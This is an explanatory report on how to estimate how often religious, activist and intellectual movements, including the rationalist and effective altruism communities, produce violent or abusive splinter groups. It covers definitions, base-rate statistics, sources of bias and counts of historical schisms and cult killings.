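# How often intellectual, religious and activist movements produce violent or abusive splinter groups

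## Deciding what counts as a harmful splinter group

Large movements often produce smaller ones. The sociologist Barker (2014) points out in *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* that early Christianity was a sect within Judaism and Methodism a sect within Christianity. Political parties, schools of psychotherapy and intellectual circles divide in much the same way. Most of these smaller groups harm nobody, but a few have killed people, and others have exploited or sexually abused their own members. When a harmful group comes to light, worried members of the parent movement and its outside critics tend to ask whether the movement has produced more such groups than similar movements usually do.

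*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Brennan, 2025) is about the rationalist community, to which Brennan belongs, and its title implies that the community has produced many cults. One of Brennan's interviewees speculated that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interestingly so. Settling the disagreement requires a count of the harmful groups and a base rate, meaning how often the same harm occurs in a defined set of comparable groups over a defined time. Both figures depend on what counts as harm and which groups are included.

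The choice of definition can greatly change the answer. Harvey writes in *Abuse in New Religious Movements* that scholars of violence in new religions have concentrated on six internationally famous cases, including Jonestown and Aum Shinrikyo, all of which ended in deaths. Harvey's own research on abuse began with about 200 movements that Inform, a British charity that collects information on minority religions, had tagged for abuse in its database. A search for allegations of abuse therefore starts with more than thirty times as many groups as a search for notorious deaths, though Harvey notes that a large share of the allegations came from the media.

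Rationalists are one of three overlapping communities in which many people worry about advanced AI. The rationalist community grew around the online forum LessWrong and a series of essays on clearer thinking by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and they fund work on global health, animal welfare and AI risk. The AI safety community consists of researchers and policy specialists who try to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm. Some of them came to the work through rationalism or effective altruism, and others have no tie to either. Brennan describes effective altruism as closely linked to the rationalist community, and says it is common for rationalists to work as programmers and donate to AI safety and global health charities. The beliefs in these communities that have unusually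 high stakes are about AI, rather than about how to weigh evidence or compare charities. Brennan writes that many rationalists expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) very soon, and that many of those expect it to cause human extinction unless people make a heroic effort to prevent it. Some effective altruists add that extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing, and so they consider preventing it more important than almost anything else a person could do.

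### Kinds of offshoot

An offshoot is a group whose members came from a larger movement and still draw on its ideas, whether or not they have broken with it. It becomes a splinter group once it separates from the movement in membership, authority or both. For example, a Bible-study circle whose members still attend the parish church is an offshoot, and it becomes a splinter group if it appoints its own elders and stops answering to the priest.

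Some offshoots begin with a schism, in which part of an organisation formally leaves to found another. Schisms tend to leave records, such as votes, signed documents or property settlements, so historians can often date them. Other offshoots begin when a new circle gathers around a new leader without anyone formally leaving. The rationalist community has no membership roll or governing body, so nobody can formally secede from it. Its offshoots are almost all informal circles or small organisations. They include the Zizians, a loose group that Brennan links to six violent deaths, and Leverage Research, an independent research organisation where, by Brennan's account, some teams became abusive and others stayed ordinary.

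Breakaway organisations and informal circles both qualify as groups, but the circles are much harder to count because their boundaries are unclear and they may have no founding date. Rosedale and Langone (2015), two officers of the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), observe that one group may differ from town to town, treat its inner and outer members differently and change over the years. A workable rule is to enter each organisation once and record which part of it did the harm, and when. Otherwise critics could count one harmful organisation several times, or defenders could attribute the harm to a few teams within it.

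Someone who acts alone on a movement's ideas does not count as a group. Brennan mentions a man whom prosecutors accuse of murdering a witness against several Zizians. Before his arrest he seems to have had little contact with the group's leader beyond reading a blog. Such acts matter when judging a movement, but they belong in a separate tally of incidents. Including them in a count of groups would inflate the rate, because each lone attacker would be counted as a harmful group while the thousands of readers who attacked nobody would not be counted at all.

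### A scale of harm

A violent group is one whose members kill people, or try to kill or seriously injure them, while acting for the group's aims or under its direction. An abusive group is one whose leaders or members repeatedly exploit, coerce, or sexually or psychologically harm other members. Some groups are both. Abuse must be repeated to count, because almost any sizeable organisation will at some point have a member who mistreats another.

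Both terms differ in meaning from "high-demand group", which is a group that claims most of its members' time, money, relationships or obedience. Monasteries and some start-ups do this. Brennan's example of a high-demand group that turned out well is Benton House, an early rationalist group house where one depressed and unemployed resident learned to program and got back on his feet.

| Harm | What it covers | How to class the group |
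|---|---|---|
| Property damage | Sabotage, arson or vandalism that injures nobody | Neither violent nor abusive; a separate count |
| Psychological and financial exploitation | Repeated intimidation, humiliation or enforced isolation of members; pressure to hand over money or work unpaid | Abusive |
| Sexual abuse | Sexual acts that leaders or members force on other members or obtain through their authority, and any with children | Abusive, if repeated |
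| Serious violence | Attempts to kill or seriously injure people for the group's aims or under its direction | Violent |
| Killing | Homicide, and suicide that the group organises or directs | Violent |

Suicide is at the top of the scale because scholars of new religions usually group it with homicide as lethal violence, and because the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Harvey cites a Kenyan church where more than 400 members were found in 2023 to have starved themselves to death, apparently at their leader's direction. A careful count would still list organised suicides separately, since a group that harms its own members poses a different danger from one that attacks strangers. It also matters who did the killing. Barker recalls a bombing in Manipur, India, that killed and injured devotees of the Hare Krishna movement. The devotees were the victims, so the attack is no evidence either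 way about whether their movement is violent.

The scale ranks acts roughly as a criminal court might, and it is a poor guide to what people suffer. A former member of one rationalist group told Brennan that the leader's cynical teaching about human motives had done more damage than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long afterwards to trust anyone. Former members also report psychological harm more than any other kind. In an Australian inquiry's anonymous questionnaire, published in the Parliament of Victoria's *Lived experiences of cults and high-control groups*, 94.9 per cent of respondents reported psychological harm, 85.8 per cent restrictions on their personal lives and 52.4 per cent physical harm. Respondents chose to answer a questionnaire about harmful groups, so the figures cannot show how common harm is among groups in general, but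 they suggest that counting only killings would miss most of what former members complain of.

### Why "cult" is a poor unit for counting

Scholars disagree about whether to use the word "cult", which many people would use to decide which groups to count. Sociologists once used it as a technical term for a group that breaks with the dominant norms of its society, as distinct from a sect, which breaks away from a church. Richardson's *Definitions of Cult* describes how a popular and strongly negative meaning replaced the technical one, and discusses proposals that scholars and courts should drop the word. By the 1980s the field had split into two camps. Psychologists and counsellors in what they called cultic studies relied on the testimony of former members and warned the public about manipulation. Sociologists and historians of religion mostly preferred "new religious movement", a term for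 recently founded religious groups outside the established churches. They doubted that the former members who spoke out were typical, and they pointed to high drop-out rates as evidence that people could leave.

Barker's objection to the term "cult" is the decisive one for anyone who wants a rate. She argues that researchers who want to find out whether a movement murders people or abuses children have to define the movement independently of murder and abuse. Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update on Cults*, for example, defines cults as groups that often exploit their members, and uses the absence of high levels of exploitation to distinguish new religious movements from cults. Under these definitions, nearly all cults and almost no new religious movements are exploitative, and fieldwork could not show otherwise.

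People also apply the label "cult" more readily to unfamiliar groups. ReligionLink's *Don't call it a cult*, a guide for journalists, passes on a test in which reporters replace a small religion's name with a large one's and see whether the sentence sounds odd. Few reporters would write that someone "escaped" the Catholic Church, even if a priest had abused that person. A count of the groups that newspapers call cults therefore partly measures which groups are small and seem strange. The Associated Press now suggests that reporters avoid the word, according to Deseret News' *Why religion scholars, journalists don't say 'cult'*.

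People who still use the word "cult" know about most of these problems. Rosedale and Langone admit they have never felt comfortable with it. They describe a continuum with a large grey area between cult and non-cult, and say that no scientific test can establish which side a group falls on. For that reason, ICSA publishes no list of cults that a researcher could count. Rosedale and Langone keep the word because no other term for group manipulation has held the public's interest, and without that interest nobody can warn the public. Other scholars of cultic studies value the word's negative connotation and apply it to political, commercial and criminal groups as readily as to religious ones. Even LSE's *The C-Word* (2024), which argues that "cult" has no academic use, accepts that the word can help survivors describe what happened to them and recover.

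Critics of the sociologists also have a point about "new religious movement". Scholars who used the neutral term tended to treat groups as innocent until proven guilty and to prefer current members' accounts to those of people who had left. Harvey, who has worked at Inform since 2001, places herself among the scholars of new religions, but she grants that they did not necessarily focus on abuse and that when they studied harm, they mostly studied deaths. Some of her colleagues now acknowledge that the field neglected former members' testimony. These admissions carry more weight than the insults the two camps used to trade, because they come from inside the field. Moore, whom opponents have called a "cult apologist", complains in *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?* that the charge is almost impossible to answer.

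The term "new religious movement" has further faults as a unit for counting. Barker herself finds difficulties with all three words: some of the groups deny being religious, some are hardly movements, and some claim centuries of history. ICSA's *The Definitional Ambiguity of Cult* notes that sociologists still argue over the term's meaning. It does not cover political factions or therapy groups, and it can also miss splinter groups of established churches. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *New Religious Movements* repeats a 1990s estimate of more than 1,500 religious groups in the United States, about half of them "nonconventional", a label that excludes sectarian offshoots of mainstream bodies. A list of offshoots drawn only from the nonconventional half would therefore omit many of them.

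The Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026) rejects "cult" for law and policy and uses a third term, "coercive high-control groups", which it identifies by their conduct rather than their beliefs. The inquiry had begun with a definition of "cult" that Langone helped write in the 1980s, and two scholars of religion and law, Thompson and Doherty (2025), had told it that its language about cults was "empirically invalid". The new term suits a criminal statute, which has to pick out harmful conduct. But it doesn't help estimate a base rate, because a group must be coercive to qualify, which is the difficulty Barker raised. A count has to select groups by a criterion that doesn't involve harm, such as descent from a parent movement, and then record which ones caused harm.

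### Fraud by a prominent member

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 when customers tried to withdraw billions of dollars that it no longer held. A year later, a New York jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud and conspiracy. He had been one of the best-known donors in effective altruism and had gone into finance to give his earnings away. FTX's charitable arm had funded work on AI safety, among other things.

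FTX could be called an offshoot of effective altruism, since its founder came from the movement and drew on its ideas about earning money to give away. It could also be called an ordinary company with a few effective altruists at the top. Either way, it falls outside the definitions of a harmful group. The fraud involved no killing or injury, and the people who lost money were customers, investors and lenders, whereas an abusive group harms its own members. A count of violent and abusive groups would therefore leave out what was probably the largest financial harm done by anyone prominent in effective altruism.

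Widening the definition to include fraud against outsiders would close that gap, but researchers would have to apply the same rule to every movement in the comparison. They would have to work through cases of dishonest church treasurers and party donors, deciding each time whether the culprit was prominent enough and whether the movement's ideas had anything to do with the crime. Barker's advice to distinguish between a movement, its leaders and its ordinary members is useful here. The FTX fraud is good evidence about one man's conduct and some evidence about how far effective altruists trusted a rich donor, but much weaker evidence about how often their movement produces abusive groups. Researchers making an honest count would report the fraud separately, alongside the total, as a different kind of harm.

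## Estimating a rate from few and notorious cases

A LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on the cults LW had*, originally ended with lessons for the forum's community. After a commenter asked how many users LessWrong has and how often cults form in general, the author deleted the lessons because the post had no base rate. Brennan's article also lacks a base rate. Brennan puts the number of rationalist groups that held highly unusual beliefs at "perhaps half a dozen", some of them apparently harmless, but doesn't estimate how many small groups the community has had altogether.

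### From a list of groups to a rate

Anyone estimating a rate must first choose whether to count movements, groups or members. In an invented example, 10 movements have 400 offshoots and 20,000 members between them. Four offshoots, from three of the movements, turn abusive, and they have 60 members in total. Then 30 per cent of the movements have produced an abusive group, 1 per cent of the groups are abusive, and 0.3 per cent of the members belong to one. All three figures are correct, so a critic could truthfully quote the first and a defender the last. The group is usually the best unit for comparing movements, because movements differ so much in size. Someone deciding whether to join a group might care more about the share of members.

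The next step is to define the event, precisely enough that two people reading the same file would classify the group in the same way. The researcher then needs a list of groups that somebody compiled without regard to whether they did harm, such as a charity register, a directory of local chapters or a forum's old meetup announcements. Newspaper archives and the files of cult-watching organisations won't do, because groups mostly get into them by causing concern. After checking every group on the list for the event, the researcher divides:

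rate per group = harmful groups ÷ all groups on the list

If the groups lasted for different lengths of time, it is better to divide by group-years, where one group existing for one year counts as one:

rate per group-year = harmful groups ÷ total years the groups existed

Suppose a list has 100 groups that lasted eight years on average, and one of them became harmful. The rate is 1 per cent per group, or 1.25 per 1,000 group-years. A group's years should count only until it first becomes harmful, since that can't happen a second time. If the yearly risk *r* is constant, the chance that a group becomes harmful within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*, or about 2.5 per cent over 20 years in this example.

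### Putting an interval around the rate

With only one harmful group in 100, luck could easily have made the count zero or three. The last step is therefore to attach a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in at least 95 per cent of repeated studies. The usual choice for small counts is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives its definition. For *x* events among *n* groups, the lower limit is the smallest rate at which *x* or more events would still have a 2.5 per cent chance of occurring. The upper limit is the largest rate at which *x* or fewer would still have that chance. Spreadsheets can calculate both limits from the beta distribution:

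lower limit = the 2.5 per cent point of Beta(*x*, *n* − *x* + 1)

upper limit = the 97.5 per cent point of Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

For 1 event in 100 groups, the lower limit solves 1 − (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.025, which gives 0.025 per cent. The upper limit solves (1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99 = 0.025, which gives about 5.4 per cent. The count is therefore compatible with anything from about one group in 4,000 to one in 18 turning harmful.

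Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it gives a range from minus 1 per cent to 3 per cent, although a rate cannot be negative. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that with a true rate of 1 per cent and 24 observations, a 95 per cent Wald interval contains the true rate about 21 per cent of the time. The exact interval is often wider than it needs to be. The Wilson interval is a compromise between the two and gives 0.2 to 5.4 per cent for the same count.

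McGrath and Burke also calculated that a researcher using the exact interval needs about 3,300 groups to estimate a rate of 1 per cent to within 0.4 percentage points. Few movements are likely to have left records of that many offshoots.

A count of zero also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If each group has a chance *p* of turning harmful, the chance that none of *n* groups does so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. For more than about 30 groups, this rate is close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains this shortcut, called the rule of three, for surgeons who report operations without a disaster. With no harmful groups among 60, the upper bound is 5 per cent (4.9 per cent without the shortcut), so a movement with 60 harmless offshoots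 hasn't shown that its rate is below 1 per cent. The rule puts the whole 5 per cent error probability at the upper end, while the two-sided exact interval splits it between both ends. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives that interval's upper limit for a count of zero as 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), which is 6 per cent for 60 groups.

These upper bounds make poor best guesses. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, though nobody had reason to think the new one was that dangerous. They recommend a Bayesian estimate, which combines the new data with what people already knew. If earlier knowledge is equivalent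 to seeing *a* harmful groups among *m*, and the new data show *x* among *n*, the estimate is (*a* + *x*) ÷ (*m* + *n*). In an invented example, earlier knowledge is equivalent to 1 harmful group in 100 and none of 60 more groups is harmful, so the estimate is 1/160, or 0.6 per cent. The weakness is that somebody has to supply the earlier knowledge. Winkler and colleagues show that even starting points meant to be neutral give different estimates when the count is zero. Two common ones would give 1.6 and 0.8 per cent for the same 60 groups.

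### The chance of at least one harmful group

If each of *n* groups independently has a chance *p* of turning harmful, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a hypothetical movement has 40 offshoots, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming violent or abusive, the chance that all of them stay harmless is 0.99^40, or 67 per cent. The chance of at least one harmful group is therefore 33 per cent. That chance passes 50 per cent at 69 offshoots and reaches 87 per cent at 200. A large movement is therefore likely to produce at least one harmful offshoot, even though each group is very unlikely to become one.

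One harmful group is therefore weak evidence that a movement is unusually dangerous, and several would be stronger evidence. In the movement with 40 offshoots, the chance of two or more harmful groups is 6 per cent, and the chance of three or more is under 1 per cent. But if there were a hundred such movements, the chance that at least one had three or more by luck would be slightly over half, and journalists would probably write about that one.

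The formula assumes that the groups turn harmful independently, but offshoots of one movement often share members, teachers and ideas. In the extreme case, all 40 groups follow one teacher and either all turn harmful or all stay harmless. The chance of at least one harmful group is then only 1 per cent, the same as the chance of 40. Most movements presumably fall in between, so the formula will tend to overstate the chance of at least one harmful group and understate the chance of several.

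Uncertainty about *p* matters even more. Across the interval for 1 event in 100, the chance of at least one harmful group among 40 ranges from 1 to 89 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. Using the 5 per cent upper bound from the 60 groups with no harmful cases, the formula gives an 87 per cent chance of at least one harmful group among the next 40.

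### Errors in the count

The best-known error is selecting on the outcome, or choosing cases because the event happened in them. The error is easy to spot when every group on a list did harm. In 2003 the political scientist Robert Pape published an analysis of all 188 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001. In 178 of them, the attackers wanted to drive foreign or central-government forces out of what they saw as their homeland, and Pape concluded that military occupation increases the risk of suicide terrorism. In *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues objected that his data show how often suicide attacks involve occupation, but his conclusion depends on how often conflicts over occupation involve suicide attacks.

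Of the 4,155 terrorist attacks in the period, Pape recorded motives only for the 188 suicide attacks. If the other 3,967 were all about occupation, only 4 per cent of occupation-related attacks were suicide attacks, while all ten attacks with other motives were. If none of the 3,967 were about occupation, every occupation-related attack was a suicide attack and almost none of the others were. The data fit both extremes. In the same way, a researcher who finds that nearly all harmful groups had a charismatic leader still doesn't know what share of groups with charismatic leaders are harmful, and when harm is rare, most of them may be harmless.

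Pape (2008), in *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism*, called Ashworth and colleagues' accusation inaccurate and said they wanted data on every imaginable occasion when somebody might have made a suicide attack. They stood by their criticism in a rejoinder. They are right that a complete list of attacks supplies only the numerator, but Pape's complaint points to a real difficulty, and they concede that data on groups with similar grievances that never turn to terror are hard to collect or even to conceptualise. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, observes that such disputes can stall because the parties disagree about the appropriate frame of comparison.

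Researchers can also select cases by outcome without meaning to. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined the claim, based on a few fast-growing economies, that repressing labour unions helps poor countries grow. The relationship disappeared across a wider set of developing countries. It looked fairly strong within East Asia, but growth there was unusually high, so choosing countries by region partly meant choosing them by outcome. Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies on cases selected without regard to outcome, and reached different conclusions each time. A researcher who samples offshoots only from a city known for its cults runs the same risk.

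A second error is to leave out small groups that left no record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 of a movement's 40 known offshoots were abusive, which is 5 per cent. If there were another 160 unrecorded reading circles and shared houses, none of them abusive, the true figure is 1 per cent. A sign of this error is a list with hardly any groups that dissolved within a year or two. Governments watch terrorist groups closely, yet even lists of these groups differ on the short-lived ones. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 Percent of Terrorist Groups Last Less Than a Year?*, compared eight large data sets and found that the share of groups that did not survive their first year ranged from 25 to 74 per cent.

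Under-reporting of abuse, by contrast, lowers the observed rate. The police usually learn of killings, but members may not describe abuse until years after they leave, if ever. A sudden rise in known cases after an inquiry or a newspaper investigation suggests that many had been hidden. If only one abusive group in four comes to light, an observed rate of 2 per cent means a true rate of 8 per cent. The fraction is usually unknown, but a researcher can estimate it by investigating a random sample of the apparently harmless groups in depth. This takes much less work than investigating them all. King and Zeng (2001), in *Explaining Rare Events in International Relations*, make a related complaint that researchers studying war waste effort collecting data on huge numbers of poorly measured non-events. Accusations can also be mistaken. One alleged cult was removed from the LessWrong post after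 a commenter reported that the main accuser no longer stood by a central claim.

When one movement's groups have lasted much longer than another's, it can have a higher rate of violence per group but a lower rate per year of group existence. Suppose one movement has had 50 groups that each lasted 20 years, two of which turned violent, and a younger movement has had 50 groups that each lasted four years, one of which turned violent. The older movement has the higher rate per group, at 4 per cent against 2 per cent, but the lower rate per 1,000 group-years, at 2 violent groups against 5. Using group-years doesn't fully solve the problem if the risk changes as groups age, so a careful researcher would also compare groups over the same stage of life, such as their first five years.

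A list of harmful groups that includes people who acted alone can badly distort the estimated rate when the number of violent groups is small. If a movement has one violent group in 100, and a critic adds two readers who attacked people on their own, the apparent rate triples to 3 per cent.

The numerator and denominator may also come from different countries or periods. The six famous cases of violence in Harvey's account include Aum Shinrikyo, which was Japanese, while one estimate of about 1,500 religious groups covers only the United States in the 1990s and leaves out groups that had already dissolved. Dividing six by 1,500 to get a rate of 0.4 per cent would therefore be a mistake. Checking the place and dates attached to each figure is enough to catch it.

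### The reference class problem

A researcher who avoids all these errors still has to decide which groups to compare a given group with. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) explains that people can classify the same event in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Hájek argues that the view of probabilities as degrees of belief, among other interpretations, faces its own version of this problem, though philosophers usually treat it as a problem for those who define probability as a frequency. If he is right, a critic can't escape the problem by relying on judgement instead of counts.

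Leverage Research is hard to classify, since one could reasonably compare it with think tanks, start-ups, therapy groups or new religions. Brennan reports that its teams wrote about human history and incubated a cryptocurrency. Some also spent hours probing one another's minds with the organisation's own psychological techniques, and factions eventually fought each other through occult rituals.

The table uses invented counts to show how much the choice could matter for a shared house whose members meditate, campaign for animals, practise group therapy and study philosophy.

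| Reference class (invented figures) | Abusive groups | Rate | Exact 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 3 of 600 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.5% |
| Activist | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Therapeutic | 6 of 150 | 4% | 1.5% to 8.5% |
| Intellectual | 0 of 60 | 0% | 0% to 6.0% |

Among 40 such houses, the chance of at least one abusive group would be 18 per cent at the religious rate and 80 per cent at the therapeutic rate. A defender would be tempted to classify the house as intellectual, and a critic as therapeutic. The intellectual class looks safest only because it is small, and the interval for its rate includes the rates of all the other classes.

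Narrowing the class makes the groups more alike but leaves fewer of them. If 2 of 12 live-in therapy groups were abusive, the rate would be 17 per cent, with an interval from 2 to 48 per cent. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when people make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. A funder overseeing hundreds of groups could therefore get more use from such rates than a member who wants to know about one group.

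Researchers can best avoid picking a convenient comparison class by naming every plausible one before looking at the counts and publishing all the rates with their intervals. They should use the same definition of harm and the same period for every class, and shouldn't add the classes together, since one group may appear in several. If a movement's rate is high compared with every class, the choice of class can't explain the result. If the rate is high compared with religious groups but ordinary compared with therapeutic ones, researchers should report both comparisons and explain which activities make each one appropriate.

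## Counting schisms and violence among religious movements

We start with religious movements because sociologists have counted both how often churches split and how many new religions have killed people. These counts measure different things. Most schisms are quarrels over doctrine, property or authority, and a split doesn't indicate that either side will hurt anyone. A group can also turn violent without splitting from anything. Peoples Temple, for example, was still a congregation of the Disciples of Christ, a mainstream Protestant denomination, when more than 900 of its members died in 1978, most of them at its Jonestown settlement in Guyana.

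### How often denominations split

In 1988 Liebman, Sutton and Wuthnow published the first statistical study of why American Protestant denominations split, covering 1890 to 1980. They counted a schism whenever a breakaway group formed a new denomination, meaning a national body that unites local congregations. Size was the strongest predictor, with larger denominations splitting more often, according to their main result as quoted in Karacuka and Leroch's *Denominational Schism* (2005). Liebman and colleagues guessed that growth makes a denomination's boundaries harder to police and gives rebels a chance to leave with some of its resources. They found no difference between Baptists, Lutherans, Methodists and Presbyterians, and concluded that theology mattered little.

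Sutton went on to extend the data. A grant record from the National Science Foundation (1990) describes a sample of 175 denominations over the same 90 years. By the time Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, published the results, they had 178 denominations and a full century. They treated each year of each denomination's existence as one observation, and found 68 schisms in 9,358 denomination-years:

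68 ÷ 9,358 = 0.0073 per year

The rate is about 7 schisms per 1,000 denomination-years, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.6 to 9.2. If the yearly rate were the same for every denomination, each would have a 14 per cent chance of splitting within 20 years and a 52 per cent chance within a century.

The rate of schism varied a great deal. Sutton and Chaves confirmed that larger denominations split more often. Their estimates imply that doubling a denomination's membership raises its rate of schism by about 35 per cent, so a denomination with a million members would split about 20 times as often as one with a thousand. Denominations in the main liberal federation, the National Council of Churches or its predecessor, split about 70 per cent less often than others of the same size and history. Membership of a conservative federation made no detectable difference, so Sutton and Chaves attribute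 the lower rate to the liberal churches' tolerance of internal dissent rather than to federation itself. The 1988 study had found a similar effect, but Sutton and Chaves call that finding suspect because the study counted any denomination that ever joined a federation as a member throughout its history.

Timing mattered too. For a denomination of 1,000 members outside the liberal federation, their model gives these yearly rates, where *t* is the number of years since the event:

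after a founding or merger: exp(−6.180 − 0.451 ln *t*)

after a schism: exp(−7.833 + 0.105 ln *t*)

One year after a founding or merger, the schism rate is 0.21 per cent, five times the 0.04 per cent that follows a schism. After 20 years both rates are about 0.05 per cent. Sutton and Chaves attribute the pattern to resistance to central control. Founding or merging a national body forces congregations to give up some independence, which provokes some to leave, while a schism separates the people who were quarrelling. The evidence is weaker for mergers than for foundings. Separate estimates for mergers pointed, if anything, towards fewer schisms immediately afterwards, but they were so imprecise that Sutton and Chaves treated mergers and foundings alike.

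The Methodist split over slavery is an example of resistance in this sense. American Methodists had disagreed about slavery since 1784, and from 1816 a compromise barred slaveholders from church office only in states where the law let them free their slaves. In 1844 the national conference tried to remove a southern bishop who had acquired slaves by inheritance and marriage, although Georgia law prevented him from freeing them. The southern delegates formed their own church two years later. After 60 years of disagreement, the immediate cause of the split was the conference's attempt to impose its authority.

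Sutton and Chaves found no effect from wars, immigration, business failures or recent schisms in other denominations. Centralised church government made no clear difference either, but they had left out the Catholic, Episcopal and Orthodox churches, which are the most centralised. With only 68 schisms and 19 variables to test, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Splitting may even do some good. The economists Karacuka and Leroch argue that members of a small church can better judge which fellow members to trust, which makes trading with one another cheaper. Whether or not they are right, the Protestant record suggests that several schisms are about what to expect in a large movement. Sutton and Chaves didn't record whether any of the new denominations harmed people, so their schism rate doesn't measure how often schisms lead to harm.

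### The best-known killings

*Violence and Religion in Perspective* (Bromley and Melton 2002), the opening chapter of a book, lists six benchmark cases of collective violence involving new religions in the second half of the twentieth century. One is the Manson Family, a small commune whose members committed a series of murders in California in 1969. The table covers the other five and relies mainly on the encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements and Violence* (Bromley 2005). Bromley's totals for Jonestown and Waco match the number of members and former members who died, so the table adds the outsiders who died there.

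| Group | Where and when | Members and former members who died | Outsiders who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples Temple | Guyana, 1978 | 914, including one defector | 4: a US congressman and three journalists |
| Branch Davidians | Waco, Texas, 1993 | 80: six on the day of the first raid and 74 in the final fire | 4 federal agents |
| Solar Temple | Switzerland, France and Quebec, 1994–97 | 74, in three episodes of 53, 16 and 5 | None |
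| Aum Shinrikyo | Japan, up to 1995 | Some of 31 murdered members and opponents | 12 subway passengers, and the rest of the 31 |
| Heaven's Gate | California, 1997 | 39, and two more in later suicides | None |

Other totals differ by a few deaths. Bromley gives 75 for the Solar Temple in one place, but his figures for the three episodes add up to 74. Even if all 31 of Aum's other victims were outsiders, at least 95 per cent of the people who died in these five cases were current or former members of the groups. Peoples Temple accounts for nearly four-fifths of the dead, so a rate based on deaths would be less stable than one based on the number of groups, and would depend mostly on whether the period included November 1978.

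Members who died did not always choose to die. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger, 2000) counts 23 children among the 74 people who died in the Waco fire. In the Solar Temple, an esoteric order whose leaders promised a "transit" to another realm, some members killed themselves, but others apparently killed former members they considered traitors and helped people die who lacked the courage for suicide. Heaven's Gate, whose members expected a spacecraft to take them to a higher level of existence, comes closest to a purely voluntary mass suicide.

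The Branch Davidians are the hardest of the five to classify. They were an offshoot of Seventh-day Adventism and expected the apocalypse to begin with an attack on their community. They still expected this when federal agents raided it over suspected weapons offences. Bromley says that scholars are more likely to blame outside provocation for Waco than for the Solar Temple or Heaven's Gate. Introvigne (2018), in *New Religious Movements and Violence*, sorts cases into violence that new religions commit, violence that others commit against them, and violence they are wrongly blamed for. Waco had elements of the first two. The deaths of four agents are a reason to count the Davidians as a violent group, whoever was responsible for the fire. The deaths of 80 members are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the group was to other people.

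### Twenty groups, but out of how many?

In another chapter of the same book, Bromley and Melton say that about twenty newer religions were implicated in multiple homicides or suicides in the late twentieth century. They don't name the twenty, so other researchers can't check the count. In a later article, Bromley gives a similar figure of fewer than two dozen groups since the 1970s.

The most readily available denominator is Melton's 1995 estimate, repeated in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, that the United States had over 1,500 religious groups, about half of them nonconventional. Dividing 20 by 1,500 gives 1.3 per cent, and dividing it by the 750 nonconventional groups gives 2.7 per cent. By the second figure, about one new religion in 40 would end in several deaths.

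Neither percentage is a true rate, because the two counts cover different places and periods. The twenty groups come from all over the world and span several decades, whereas the 1,500 are American groups that existed around the time of Melton's count. The 1,500 therefore exclude groups that had already dissolved or destroyed themselves. Both mismatches make new religions look more dangerous than they are. Bromley and Melton call the violent cases a tiny fraction of all religious groups, since the United States alone has more than 2,000 and other continents have many more.

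A fairer comparison would use the same country and the same generation of groups for both figures. Bromley estimates that half of the 2,000 or more American groups date from after 1960, which gives a denominator of about 1,000. At least five American groups founded since 1960 have been responsible for several deaths:

- the Manson Family
- Heaven's Gate
- the Church of the Lamb of God, a polygamist sect whose leader, Ervil LeBaron, had rivals and defectors murdered in the 1970s
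- the Nation of Yahweh, a Miami group whose members committed a series of murders in the 1980s
- a breakaway from the Reorganized Church of Jesus Christ of Latter Day Saints, whose leader, Jeffrey Lundgren, and followers murdered a family of five in 1989.

The count excludes Peoples Temple and the Branch Davidians because both were founded before 1960. Five in 1,000 is 0.5 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent. If the 1,000 groups appeared at an even pace over about 40 years, they had existed for an average of 20 years each, or 20,000 group-years in total. The rate is then 0.25 violent groups per 1,000 group-years. Protestant denominations split at roughly 30 times that rate.

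These figures are better matched but still rough. Five is a minimum, since a search of court records and local newspapers might well find more cases, and the 1,000 groups still include only those that survived. The interval accounts for chance but not for either of these errors. The threshold of several deaths also leaves out failed attempts. For example, it excludes a 1984 biological attack on a town in Oregon by followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Rajneesh, which made about 750 people ill but killed nobody.

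A researcher could get a better sample from a list compiled before most of the killings, such as the 1978 edition of Melton's *Encyclopedia of American Religions*, which Sutton and Chaves used to trace their denominations. A researcher who followed every group in it for the next 20 years would include those that later dissolved and would avoid choosing groups with hindsight. The sample would still miss groups founded after 1978, and congregations such as Peoples Temple that belonged to a larger denomination.

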